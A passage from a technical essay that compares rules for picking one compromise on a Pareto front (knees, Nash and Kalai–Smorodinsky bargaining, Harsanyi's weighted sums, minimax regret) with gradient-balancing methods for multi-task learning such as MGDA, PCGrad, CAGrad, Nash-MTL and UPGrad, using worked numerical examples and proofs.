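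The argument is convincing when the front has a sharp corner. Suppose the front is two straight segments, from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1) and from there to (1, 0). Lowering either loss from the corner raises the other by nine times as much. Anyone who minimizes a weighted sum of the losses will therefore choose the corner, unless they give one loss at least nine times the weight of the other. The distance rules also choose it, as do the bargaining rules described below if they start from (1, 1).

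Smooth fronts are harder. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) notes that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes the knee as the point of greatest curvature, but locates it as the point farthest from the straight line joining the two ends of the front. On the lopsided front these are different points. The distance from the line is

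$$\frac{1-f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2},$$

which is largest at $t=0.5$. The curvature is largest at $t=1$, where $f_1$ has its worst value.

Neither point fits the verbal definition of a knee. At $t=0.5$, lowering one loss by 0.01 raises the other by only about 0.01. At $t=1$, lowering $f_1$ by 0.01 raises $f_2$ by only 0.0001. This front has no knee in that sense, but both formulas still return a point.

### The Nash bargaining solution

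Bargaining theory starts from requirements instead of shapes. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in various ways and asks what each should expect to gain. To apply the theory to training, we treat each objective as a player whose utility rises as its loss falls. The disagreement point $d$ is then a vector of losses. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the gains over $d$:

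$$\max\ \prod_i (d_i-f_i)\quad\text{subject to } f_i\le d_i \text{ for every } i.$$

If $d$ is the nadir point $(1,1)$, the product is $(1-t)\big(1-(1-t)^2\big)$. It is largest at $t=1-1/\sqrt3\approx 0.423$, where the losses are (0.423, 0.333). Near this point, a change that raises one gain by 1% lowers the other by about 1%.

The product looks arbitrary, but it follows from four axioms:

- *Pareto optimality.* No attainable outcome dominates the chosen one.
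- *Symmetry.* If swapping the players leaves the problem unchanged, they receive equal gains.
- *Scale invariance.* Changing the unit or zero point of a player's utility does not change which outcome the rule chooses.
- *Contraction independence.* If some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still chooses it.

Nash defends the last axiom by arguing that two people who consider an outcome fair should be willing to agree not to pursue certain other outcomes.

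For two players, the proof starts by rescaling the gains so that the disagreement point is $(0,0)$ and the outcome with the largest product is $(1,1)$. No attainable pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. Nash assumes the attainable set is convex, so if one did, the whole segment from $(1,1)$ to that pair would be attainable, and some point on it would have a product above 1. The attainable set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose gains add up to at most 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose $(1,1)$. By contraction independence, it must also choose $(1,1)$ in the original set.

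#### Where convexity comes from

Nash makes the set of possible utilities convex by allowing lotteries. The players can toss a coin between any two available outcomes, which gives them expected utilities halfway between those of the two outcomes. On the lopsided front, adding all the outcomes that are worse than some point on the curve is enough to make the set convex, and it does not change the choice.

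Other problems need a coin toss for the rule to pick a single compromise. Suppose a team has two networks with losses (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a baseline with losses (4, 4). The product of the improvements over the baseline is 3 for both networks, so the rule cannot choose between them. Tossing a coin for each input to decide which network to use gives expected losses of (2, 2) and a product of 4. A team that must ship a single network cannot do this. If its only other option has losses (2.4, 2.4), the product for that option is 2.56, so the rule favours the two lopsided networks. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume a closed and convex set to guarantee that the solution exists and is unique.

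The training method Nash-MTL also uses the product but, according to Hu and colleagues, applies it to the direction of each update instead of the final losses.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replace Nash's axiom of contraction independence and obtain a different unique solution for two players.

Suppose the disagreement point is (1, 1), and the front consists of straight segments joining (0, 1), (0.25, 0.25) and (1, 0). Nash's rule chooses (0.25, 0.25). A better training method then moves the front to the segment from (0, 0.3) to (1, 0). Everything attainable before is still attainable, and the best value of each loss is still 0. But Nash's rule now chooses (0, 0.3), so the better method raises the second task's loss from 0.25 to 0.3.

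*Monotonicity* rules this out. If new outcomes become available and the best possible value of each objective stays the same, no objective may end up worse. With Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, this singles out the outcome at which every objective achieves the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

$$\frac{d_1-f_1}{d_1-z_1}=\frac{d_2-f_2}{d_2-z_2}.$$

The chosen point is where the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the front. After the improvement in the example, its losses are about (0.23, 0.23), lower than before on both tasks. On the lopsided front with $d=(1,1)$, the two fractions are $1-t$ and $1-(1-t)^2$, and setting them equal gives $t\approx 0.382$.

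To prove uniqueness, we rescale the gains so that $d$ is $(0,0)$ and the largest possible gains are $(1,1)$. Let $(g,g)$ be the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and consider the smaller set with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(g,g)$ and $(0,1)$. This set is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies the axioms must choose $(g,g)$ from it. The full set contains this smaller set and has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity each player must still receive at least $g$. Since $(g,g)$ is Pareto optimal, it is the only point in the full set that gives both players at least $g$, so the rule must choose it.

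If we equalize the gains themselves instead of the fractions, we get the *egalitarian* rule, which coincides with the worst-loss rule when every $d_i-z_i$ is the same. It satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no objective gets worse when the attainable set grows. But it is not scale invariant, because it treats a unit of one loss as comparable to a unit of another.

Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, argue for targeting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in problems with four or more objectives. In such problems, almost every solution is nondominated, and mapping the whole front takes too many resource-intensive evaluations. Their algorithm searches only for the one central solution, and they test it on problems with four, six, eight and nine objectives. The approach assumes that all objectives are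 equally important, and they consider the standard solution useless if one matters more.

### The rules on one front

The table shows each rule's choice on the lopsided front before and after two changes to how we measure $f_2$. The bargaining rules start from the nadir point, measured on the same scales as the losses.

| Rule | Chosen $t$ | Losses | $t$ if $f_2$ is multiplied by 4 | $t$ if $f_2$ is replaced by $\sqrt{f_2}$ |
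|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.875 | every $t$ ties |
| Knee, farthest from the line | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | every $t$ ties |
| Nash | 0.423 | (0.423, 0.333) | 0.423 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance to the ideal point | 0.410 | (0.410, 0.348) | 0.718 | 0.5 |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.382 | (0.382, 0.382) | 0.610 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | (0.382, 0.382) | 0.382 | 0.5 |

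Adding up the errors on four outputs instead of averaging them, for example, multiplies $f_2$ by 4. This moves the equal-weight choice to $t=0.875$, most of the way to the end of the front, and also changes the choices made by both distance rules. Dividing each loss by its range on the front removes this dependence on scale, but it requires finding the ideal and nadir points and assumes that going from best to worst matters equally for every objective. Binois and colleagues ask whether improving a network's entropy by 0.05 is worth 0.05 seconds of extra prediction time, a question that can't be answered with a formula.

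Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the knee pass this test. None of the rules passes the next test, which makes a change like switching from mean squared error to root-mean-square error. Each rule either changes its choice or no longer has a unique one, as we would expect from the invariance argument for two objectives.

#### Ranks in place of losses

Binois and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by using ranks. They draw parameter settings at random, replace each loss with the share of settings that do at least as well on that loss, and apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to these shares, with $(1,1)$ as the disagreement point. Applying a strictly increasing function to a loss does not change the result.

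The result depends on the distribution from which we draw the settings, as Binois and colleagues acknowledge. If $t$ is uniform on the lopsided front, the shares are $t$ and $1-t$, so the rule gives $t=0.5$. If we reparametrize the same problem as $t=u^2$ and draw $u$ uniformly, the shares are $\sqrt t$ and $1-\sqrt t$, and the rule gives $t=0.25$. Biasing the outcome toward one objective is harder by changing the distribution than by rescaling a loss, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

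### The disagreement point and bargaining power

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a designer has to specify and usually leaves implicit. It can have a large effect on which solution is chosen. If we replace the disagreement point (1, 1) with the losses of last year's model, (1, 0.5), the Nash product becomes $(1-t)\big(0.5-(1-t)^2\big)$ and the choice moves from $t=0.423$ to $t=0.592$. The losses there are (0.592, 0.167), with the second task doing better than before because its fallback loss is lower.

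This makes sense for human bargainers, because someone with a good alternative can walk away. That reason doesn't apply to loss functions, and a team might just as reasonably think that a task on which last year's model did well should now have lower priority.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice also moves, to a point that depends on which version of the rule is used. One version keeps $z$ as the ideal point of the whole front and chooses $t=0.5$. Kıbrıs measures each player's largest gain only over outcomes that leave nobody worse off than at $d$, which gives $t\approx 0.563$.

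Using the nadir point as $d$ undermines one of Nash's axioms, although it seems more neutral. Suppose a new requirement rules out every $t$ below 0.3. With $d$ fixed at (1, 1), Nash's rule still chooses $t = 0.423$. But the nadir point of the remaining front is (1, 0.49), and if $d$ moves there, the choice changes to about 0.596, even though 0.423 is still available.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) computes the disagreement point by training. A competitive phase first searches for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own decisions, and a second phase bargains from that point. This gives the disagreement point a definite meaning, but Binois and colleagues observe that using an equilibrium this way requires dividing the decision variables among the players beforehand.

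Symmetry carries a preference too. Without it, Nash's other axioms allow any rule that maximizes

$$(d_1-f_1)^{p}(d_2-f_2)^{1-p},$$

where $p$ between 0 and 1 is the first player's *bargaining power*. From (1, 1), this rule chooses $t=1-\sqrt{p/(2-p)}$. With $p=0.75$ the choice is 0.225, with $p=0.25$ it is 0.622, and as $p$ varies, the choice covers the entire front. Efficiency, scale invariance and contraction independence therefore exclude nothing on this front. The axiom that picks out 0.423 is the one that treats the objectives as equals.

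### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gives a different kind of axiomatic argument, which supports a weighted sum. In it, an evaluator ranks outcomes on behalf of several parties, who are people in the original but can also stand for objectives.

The theorem has two premises. The first is that each party and the evaluator rank lotteries according to *expected utility theory*. This requires a complete and transitive ranking. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not change which of them is better, and no outcome may be so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The second premise is a Pareto condition on lotteries. If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the evaluator, and if some party also finds it better, the evaluator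 does too. It follows that the evaluator's utility is

$$W=\sum_i a_i u_i+\text{constant},\qquad a_i>0,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of party $i$. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, separates the parts of this result. If the evaluator only has to be indifferent whenever all the parties are, $W$ is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be zero or negative.

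*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an elementary derivation. For two parties, an outcome is a pair of utilities between 0 and 1, and $W(0,0)=0$ by convention.

1. Compare a coin toss between $(a,b)$ and $(0,0)$ with a coin toss between $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$. The first party has an even chance of $a$ or 0 in both, and the second has an even chance of $b$ or 0. Both parties are indifferent, so the evaluator is too, and $W(a,b)=W(a,0)+W(0,b)$.
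2. Compare $(a,0)$ for certain with a lottery that gives $(1,0)$ with probability $a$ and $(0,0)$ otherwise. Both parties are again indifferent, so $W(a,0)=a\,W(1,0)$. In the same way, $W(0,b)=b\,W(0,1)$.
3. Therefore $W(a,b)=a\,W(1,0)+b\,W(0,1)$, which is a weighted sum.

The weights $W(1,0)$ and $W(0,1)$ are the evaluator's own judgments of how good it is when one party gets its best outcome and the other gets its worst. The axioms require only that both weights be positive.

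#### How little this settles on one front

If the utilities are $-f_1$ and $-f_2$, the point $t$ on the lopsided front maximizes the weighted sum of utilities when the ratio of the first weight to the second is $2(1-t)$. A ratio of 1 gives $t=0.5$, a ratio of 1.155 gives Nash's choice, and a ratio of 1.236 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. Every point except $t=1$ maximizes the sum for some pair of positive weights.

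The theorem excludes evaluators who change the weights whenever the attainable set changes, as the bargaining rules in effect do. It also excludes an evaluator who scores each outcome by its lowest utility. Such an evaluator gives an expected score of $1/2$ to a coin toss between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ but 0 to one between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, even though both parties are indifferent between the two tosses.

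#### The disputed assumptions

Someone who cares whether the parties succeed or fail together can reply that the fault is in the Pareto condition, not in the evaluator. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite philosophers and economists who accept the condition for outcomes that are certain but not for lotteries, as well as critics of expected utility theory, including Peter Diamond. With equal weights, the evaluator is indifferent between giving the first party everything and tossing a coin to decide which party gets everything, whereas many people think the coin toss is fairer.

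The derivation also requires outcomes such as $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$ to exist, at least hypothetically. Harsanyi did not state this assumption in 1955. The theorem holds without it, though the weights may not be unique. Small violations of the Pareto conditions change the conclusion only slightly. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violations are bounded by a positive number, the evaluator's utility differs from a weighted sum by at most half that number.

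According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. He objected that utilities in expected utility theory encode attitudes to risk and need not be proportional to well-being. They need not be proportional to a training loss either. If each party's utility is $-f_i^2$ instead of $-f_i$, equal weights select $t=0.410$, the point closest to the ideal point. So a developer who adds up raw losses assumes that a guaranteed loss of 1 is as bad as an even chance of 0 or 2.

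Justifying equal weights requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply this principle to a vision model, someone would first have to decide which error in depth estimation is as bad as a given error in labelling an image.

### The case for a default

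Defenders of these rules can accept all of this and still argue that someone has to choose. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* considers the case where no decision maker is available, or where the decision maker cannot choose from the Pareto set. The system must still return one solution, and the tutorial says that any method can only "guess" what the decision maker would want. Chen and colleagues report that when one model is enough, multi-task learning usually treats all objectives as equally important.

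Even without knowing the user's preferences, we can choose a solution that limits how poorly it could suit them. Suppose the user judges solutions by $\lambda f_1+(1-\lambda)f_2$, where $\lambda$ is unknown. The *regret* of a solution is the amount by which its weighted sum exceeds the lowest attainable one. For any fixed $t$, regret is a convex function of $\lambda$, so it is largest either at $\lambda=0$, where it equals $(1-t)^2$, or at $\lambda=1$, where it equals $t$. The largest regret is therefore smallest when $t=(1-t)^2$, at $t\approx 0.382$. Choosing that point limits regret to about 0.382 for every such user, whereas regret can reach 1 at either end of the front.

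This is an argument for choosing somewhere in the middle, but its result depends on the units of the losses. Multiplying $f_2$ by 4 changes the choice to $t=0.610$. The argument also guards against the worst case, which is a poor guide when there is evidence about what users want. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) finds that users often prefer knees but sometimes want an extreme, such as a web service with low latency and a high cost.

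Defenders also argue that people can inspect a stated axiom. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls the decision between maximizing a product of gains and equalizing normalized gains "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". A critic can object to contraction independence by giving an example in which progress hurts one of the tasks. It is much harder to criticize a compromise that resulted from a learning rate and an arbitrary choice of units for the losses.

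Inspection works best if people choose the rule before they see the results. Nalebuff (2019) warns that negotiators can favour whichever axioms suit them, because Nash's axioms and those of Kalai and Smorodinsky lead to different outcomes. On the lopsided front, someone who favoured the first task would argue for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives that task a loss of 0.382, while someone who favoured the second would argue for the equal-weight sum, which gives the second task a loss of 0.25.

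The reply therefore justifies using a default when nobody can be asked, provided the developer discloses the rule, the scales and the disagreement point. It is no reason to keep the default once a user can state a preference, because the rule was only a substitute for that preference.

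## Gradient methods that balance objectives without fixed weights

Someone has to choose a compromise rule, and often a scale and a disagreement point. Gradient balancing methods seem to avoid these choices because they compute new weights from the gradients at every training step, rather than using weights set in advance.

### The case against choosing weights

In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun argue that setting weights requires knowing how important each task is relative to the others, which people usually don't know. They can use a rule of thumb or search over many settings, training once for each. The paper's experiments have up to 40 tasks, and trying just two values for each of 40 weights would take about a trillion runs. Sener and Koltun propose improving all the tasks together until no update direction improves them all.

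They also write that minimizing a weighted sum is "only valid if tasks are not competing". This claim is too strong, because a global minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal even when the tasks compete. Choosing the weights is still difficult.

Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, object that a combined loss can sacrifice some objectives, which they consider undesirable when nobody knows the objectives' relative importance. Balancing methods also suit large networks because one training run produces one model. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) calls them "single-solution solvers".

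Another argument concerns optimization, not preferences. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, accept the average loss as the goal but argue that gradient descent can fail to reach it when three conditions coincide:

- The gradients *conflict*, meaning that their dot product is negative.
- One gradient is much longer than the other, so it dominates the step.
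- The loss curves steeply upward, so the step helps the dominant task less than its slope predicts and hurts the other task more.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, built a two-parameter problem with these features. Gradient descent on the average loss got stuck in two of five runs, jumping between the walls of a steep valley. Three balancing methods reached the Pareto set in all five. On this view, balancing is a better way to reach a solution someone has already chosen.

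### MGDA and the shortest vector

MGDA looks for the update that helps the slowest-improving objective most. If a training step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the step size, then objective $i$ falls at the rate $\nabla f_i\cdot d$. MGDA chooses $d$ to solve

$$\max_d\ \Big[\min_i \nabla f_i\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\Big].$$

Without the second term, doubling $d$ would double every rate and there would be no best choice.

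The solution is $g^*$, the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients. For any $d$, the smallest of the rates is at most their weighted average $g^*\cdot d$. The expression in brackets is therefore at most

$$g^*\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2=\tfrac12\|g^*\|^2-\tfrac12\|d-g^*\|^2\le\tfrac12\|g^*\|^2.$$

The choice $d=g^*$ reaches this bound, because $\nabla f_i\cdot g^*\ge\|g^*\|^2$ for every $i$, as the separating-hyperplane argument showed. No other $d$ does.

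The gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ mirror the earlier pair, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the shortest vector, $(0.8,0.4)$, and both objectives fall at a rate of 0.8. A plain average, $(0.5,1)$, would lower the first objective at a rate of 0.5 and the second at a rate of 2.

The rates are equal whenever both weights are positive, because the shortest vector is then perpendicular to the segment between the two gradients. For two objectives there is a formula for the weight on the first:

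$$\lambda=\frac{(\nabla f_2-\nabla f_1)\cdot\nabla f_2}{\|\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2\|^2},$$

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1.

#### The algorithm

For a network with a shared encoder, each training step in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* works as follows:

1. Update each output layer with the gradient of its own task's loss.
2. Compute each task's gradient for the shared parameters, and the dot products between these gradients.
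3. Start from equal weights. Find the task whose gradient has the smallest dot product with the current weighted average, and shift weight to that task until the average is as short as possible. Repeat until the weights settle.
4. Move the shared parameters against the resulting average.

The third step uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for problems of this kind. In the example, it needs one iteration. The plain average has a dot product of 0.5 with the first gradient and 2 with the second, so the algorithm raises the first task's weight from 0.5 to 0.8.

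Step 2 takes the most computation because it needs one backward pass through the encoder per task. Sener and Koltun avoid this by using gradients with respect to the encoder's output, which a single pass provides for all tasks. The length of the weighted average of these gradients, times a factor that does not depend on the weights, is an upper bound on the length that MGDA minimizes. The weights that minimize this bound may differ from MGDA's.

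#### How fast the gap closes

Suppose that moving a distance $r$ changes each gradient by at most $Lr$. With a step size of $1/L$,

$$f_i\Big(\theta-\frac{g^*}{L}\Big)\le f_i(\theta)-\frac1L\nabla f_i\cdot g^*+\frac1{2L}\|g^*\|^2\le f_i(\theta)-\frac{\mathcal G(\theta)^2}{2L}.$$

Each step lowers every objective by at least $\mathcal G^2/(2L)$, where $\mathcal G$ is the stationarity gap at that step. If some objective starts $\Delta$ above its lower bound, it can't fall by more than $\Delta$ in total, so the smallest gap in $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{2L\Delta/T}$. With $L=1$ and $\Delta=2$, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 40,000 steps, and halving the gap can take four times as many.

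Sampaio proves that for non-convex objectives, no gradient-based method can converge faster than order $1/\sqrt T$ in the worst case. Gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum achieves the same order, because the length of any weighted average of the gradients is at least the gap. For convex objectives the best possible order is $1/T$, which Sampaio achieves with an accelerated form of gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum. Speed of convergence to stationarity is therefore not a reason to prefer balancing methods over fixed weights.

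### Four changes to the update

Later methods combine the gradients differently. To compare these methods, take the conflicting gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,2)$. Moving against their average, $(-0.5,1)$, lowers the second objective at a rate of 3 but raises the first at a rate of 0.5.

PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Here $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.5,0.5)$, which is perpendicular to the second gradient, and $(-2,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. A small gradient step using their sum, $(0.5,2.5)$, lowers both objectives. With three or more tasks, PCGrad makes these corrections one at a time in random order, and the result can still conflict with some gradient. Yu and colleagues also give conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one ordinary gradient step. One condition is a large step size. For a quadratic loss, an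 ordinary step of that size doesn't lower the total loss, so a smaller ordinary step would also improve on it.

CAGrad, from Liu and colleagues, chooses the update $d$ that maximizes the slowest rate of improvement among the objectives, subject to $\|d-g_0\|\le c\|g_0\|$, where $g_0$ is the average gradient. Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA's direction. If $c$ is below 1, the update always has a positive dot product with $g_0$, so small steps lower the average loss and the method converges to a stationary point of that average. With $c=0.5$, the example gives about $(0.06,1)$, which just avoids raising the first objective.

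Nash-MTL applies the Nash bargaining solution to each step. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the tasks as players, the rates of improvement as their utilities, and leaving the parameters unchanged as the disagreement point. Among steps of a given length, the best one maximizes the product of the rates. If the columns of $G$ are the gradients, the update is $G\alpha$, where the positive weights $\alpha$ solve

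$$G^\top G\,\alpha=\frac1\alpha,$$

with $1/\alpha$ taken entry by entry. For two tasks, this amounts to scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them. Solving for the weights takes time, but they need not be recomputed at every step. On ten simulated robot tasks, recomputing them every 100 steps cut the time per episode from 40.7 to 7.9 seconds, while the success rate fell from 91% to 87%. Navon and colleagues also tried gradients with respect to the encoder's output, the shortcut used for MGDA, and found that it made their method much worse.

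UPGrad, from Quinton and Rey, replaces each gradient with the nearest point in the *dual cone*, the set of directions that don't conflict with any gradient, and averages the results. For two tasks this is half of PCGrad's update, here $(0.25,1.25)$, but UPGrad also avoids conflict with three or more tasks. It keeps each gradient's influence proportional to its length, so one tiny gradient can't stop training as it can with MGDA. Quinton and Rey tested this by treating every training image as a separate objective. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, UPGrad reached 48.1% test accuracy and MGDA 32.9%. They trained on only 1,024 images, so the accuracies are low for all methods.

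#### Reaching the front in the convex case

Two of these papers give guarantees stronger than stationarity when the losses are convex. Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's losses converge to the Pareto front if its weights stay bounded and some technical conditions hold. On the earlier losses $x^2$ and $x^2+(y-1)^2$, MGDA goes from $(1,5)$ to $(0,5)$ and stops. The gradients of these losses never conflict, so UPGrad follows their plain average and reaches the common minimum at $(0,1)$.

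Navon and colleagues state a similar theorem for Nash-MTL, but it is too strong. With the theorem's step size, which shrinks along with the shortest gradient, Nash-MTL goes from $(1,5)$ to about $(0,4.16)$, where the losses are about $(0,10)$. This limit is only weakly Pareto optimal, since $(0,1)$ dominates it. The theorem assumes that the parameters with a loss below any given level form a bounded set, which is false for $x^2$ in two dimensions, but adding $(|y|-10)^2$ to the first loss wherever $|y|>10$ satisfies the assumption without changing the run.

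A fixed step size causes a different problem because the steps don't get shorter near a solution. The equation for $\alpha$ implies that the update's length is always $\sqrt m$ for $m$ tasks. Hu and colleagues observed this constant length in their experiments and left the unscaled version out of one comparison because it was unstable.

### A condition that covers many methods

Hu and colleagues give a simple condition for convergence to stationarity. At each step, the update $d$ must lie in the convex hull of the gradients and must not conflict with any of them.

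The proof looks at the total loss $F=\sum_i f_i$. Since $d$ is in the hull, $d=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla f_i$ with each $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. Every product $\nabla f_i\cdot d$ is non-negative, so multiplying it by $\lambda_i$ can't increase it:

$$\nabla F\cdot d=\sum_i\nabla f_i\cdot d\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla f_i\cdot d=\|d\|^2.$$

If $L$ now bounds how fast the gradient of $F$ changes, a step of size $1/L$ lowers $F$ by at least $\|d\|^2/(2L)$. The losses are bounded below, so $\|d\|$ becomes small. No vector in the hull is shorter than the stationarity gap, so the gap becomes small too, again at the rate $1/\sqrt T$.

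MGDA meets the condition directly. Nash-MTL and UPGrad meet it once their updates are rescaled to lie in the convex hull of the gradients. CAGrad may not meet it, because its update can conflict with an objective's gradient. A more general theorem in the same paper covers many such methods.

Under this condition, a run can even switch between methods at random from one step to the next and still converge, which Hu and colleagues confirmed on a test problem. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't determine which stationary point a run reaches. In an experiment on predicting income levels, with one accuracy objective and two fairness objectives, MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy with fairness gaps of 61.0% and 7.6%. A method that projects the average gradient onto the dual cone did better on all three measures, with 79.0% accuracy and gaps of 54.0% and 6.2%, although the theory covers both methods.

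Hu and colleagues also propose *capped MGDA*, which limits the weight on any one gradient. Ordinary MGDA stops if two gradients are exact opposites. In their test, ten clients trained a shared image classifier while an attacker submitted a reversed gradient. MGDA gave weights near one half to the two opposing gradients and barely changed the classifier, while the capped version reached much higher accuracy. But the cap is another setting to choose, and the capped update can make some objectives worse.

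### The preference in the start and the units

None of these methods asks for a preference, but each run still ends at one solution. For the parabolas $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2$, MGDA's choice depends entirely on the start:

| Start | What MGDA does | Final losses |
|---|---|---|
| left of 0 | follows the slope of $f_1$, which is the smaller, to $x=0$ | (0, 4) |
| between 0 and 2 | does not move | those at the start |
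| right of 2 | follows the slope of $f_2$, which is the smaller, to $x=2$ | (4, 0) |

When started outside the interval, the supposedly balanced method gives one objective its best value and the other its worst value on the front. PCGrad and UPGrad stop once they enter the interval. CAGrad with $c<1$ continues to $x=1$ because it minimizes the equal-weight average. Its result is independent of the starting point in this example only because it fixes the weights.

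*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* describes MGDA's dependence on its starting point as a key disadvantage, because it makes the end point hard to control. However, with small enough steps, MGDA makes no objective worse than it was at the start, which is useful when updating a model already in service. This guarantee rules out very few solutions when training starts from random parameters, because almost any trained network is better than the start on every task.

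MGDA's update also depends on the objectives' units. If we multiply the second objective by 10, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ become $(1,0)$ and $(0,20)$, and MGDA's weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.998 and 0.002. In its original units, the second objective then falls at a rate of about 0.1 instead of 0.8. So a developer who scales up a loss because it is important slows its progress relative to the other loss.

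The next table shows what each method does with the conflicting gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,2)$. The last two columns show the decrease in $f_2$ per unit decrease in $f_1$, always in the original units.

| Method | Update | Rate for $f_1$ | Rate for $f_2$ | Fall in $f_2$ per unit of $f_1$ | Same, if $f_2$ is multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 3 | $f_1$ rises | $f_1$ rises |
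| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 0.54 | 1.53 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| UPGrad | (0.25, 1.25) | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.06, 1) | 0.06 | 1.88 | 32 | $f_1$ rises |

Before the change of units, the five balancing methods all improve both objectives, but at exchange rates that range from 1 to 32. Only Nash-MTL is unaffected by the change of units. Navon and colleagues call scale invariance the one unnatural assumption in their setting and defend it because a single large gradient could dominate without it. Their defense is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about how to treat the tasks.

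MGDA's bias toward short gradients also shows up in trained networks. Navon and colleagues trained one network to label objects in indoor scenes, estimate depth and predict surface orientation. MGDA's average error on surface orientation was 24.9 degrees, lower than Nash-MTL's 25.3, but it scored 30.5 on labelling, where higher is better, compared with 40.1 for Nash-MTL.

Tuning a method can also reintroduce fixed weights. In an experiment on predicting 11 properties of molecules, Navon and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using the average percentage change across the properties, which gives each property the same weight.

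*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) makes the preference in Nash-MTL explicit by giving each task a bargaining weight $p_i$. Nash-MTL is the special case with equal weights. For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, equal weights make $f_2$ fall twice as fast as $f_1$, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make $f_2$ fall two-thirds as fast as $f_1$. These weights rank update directions, not final solutions. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ in the parabola example, no step improves both objectives, so the method doesn't move, whatever the weights.

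### Noisy gradients

In practice, training estimates each gradient from a *mini-batch*, a small random sample of the data. With fixed weights, the errors average out over many steps. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the errors don't average out with MGDA, because its weights depend nonlinearly on the noisy gradients.

Suppose there is one parameter and the true slopes are 1 and −1, so the point is Pareto stationary. Mini-batches give the first slope exactly but estimate the second as −3 or 1 with equal probability. When the estimate is −3, the shortest weighted average of the two slopes is 0. When it is 1, both slopes are 1, so the shortest average is also 1. The mean update is therefore 0.5, and the run tends to drift away from a point where exact MGDA would stop. The equal-weight average is −1 or 1, which has the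 correct mean of 0.

One remedy, Liu and Vicente's stochastic version of MGDA, uses increasingly large mini-batches. MoCo, a method from Fernando and colleagues, instead keeps a running average of each gradient and computes the weights from these averages. It converges to Pareto stationarity for non-convex losses without increasing the batch size.

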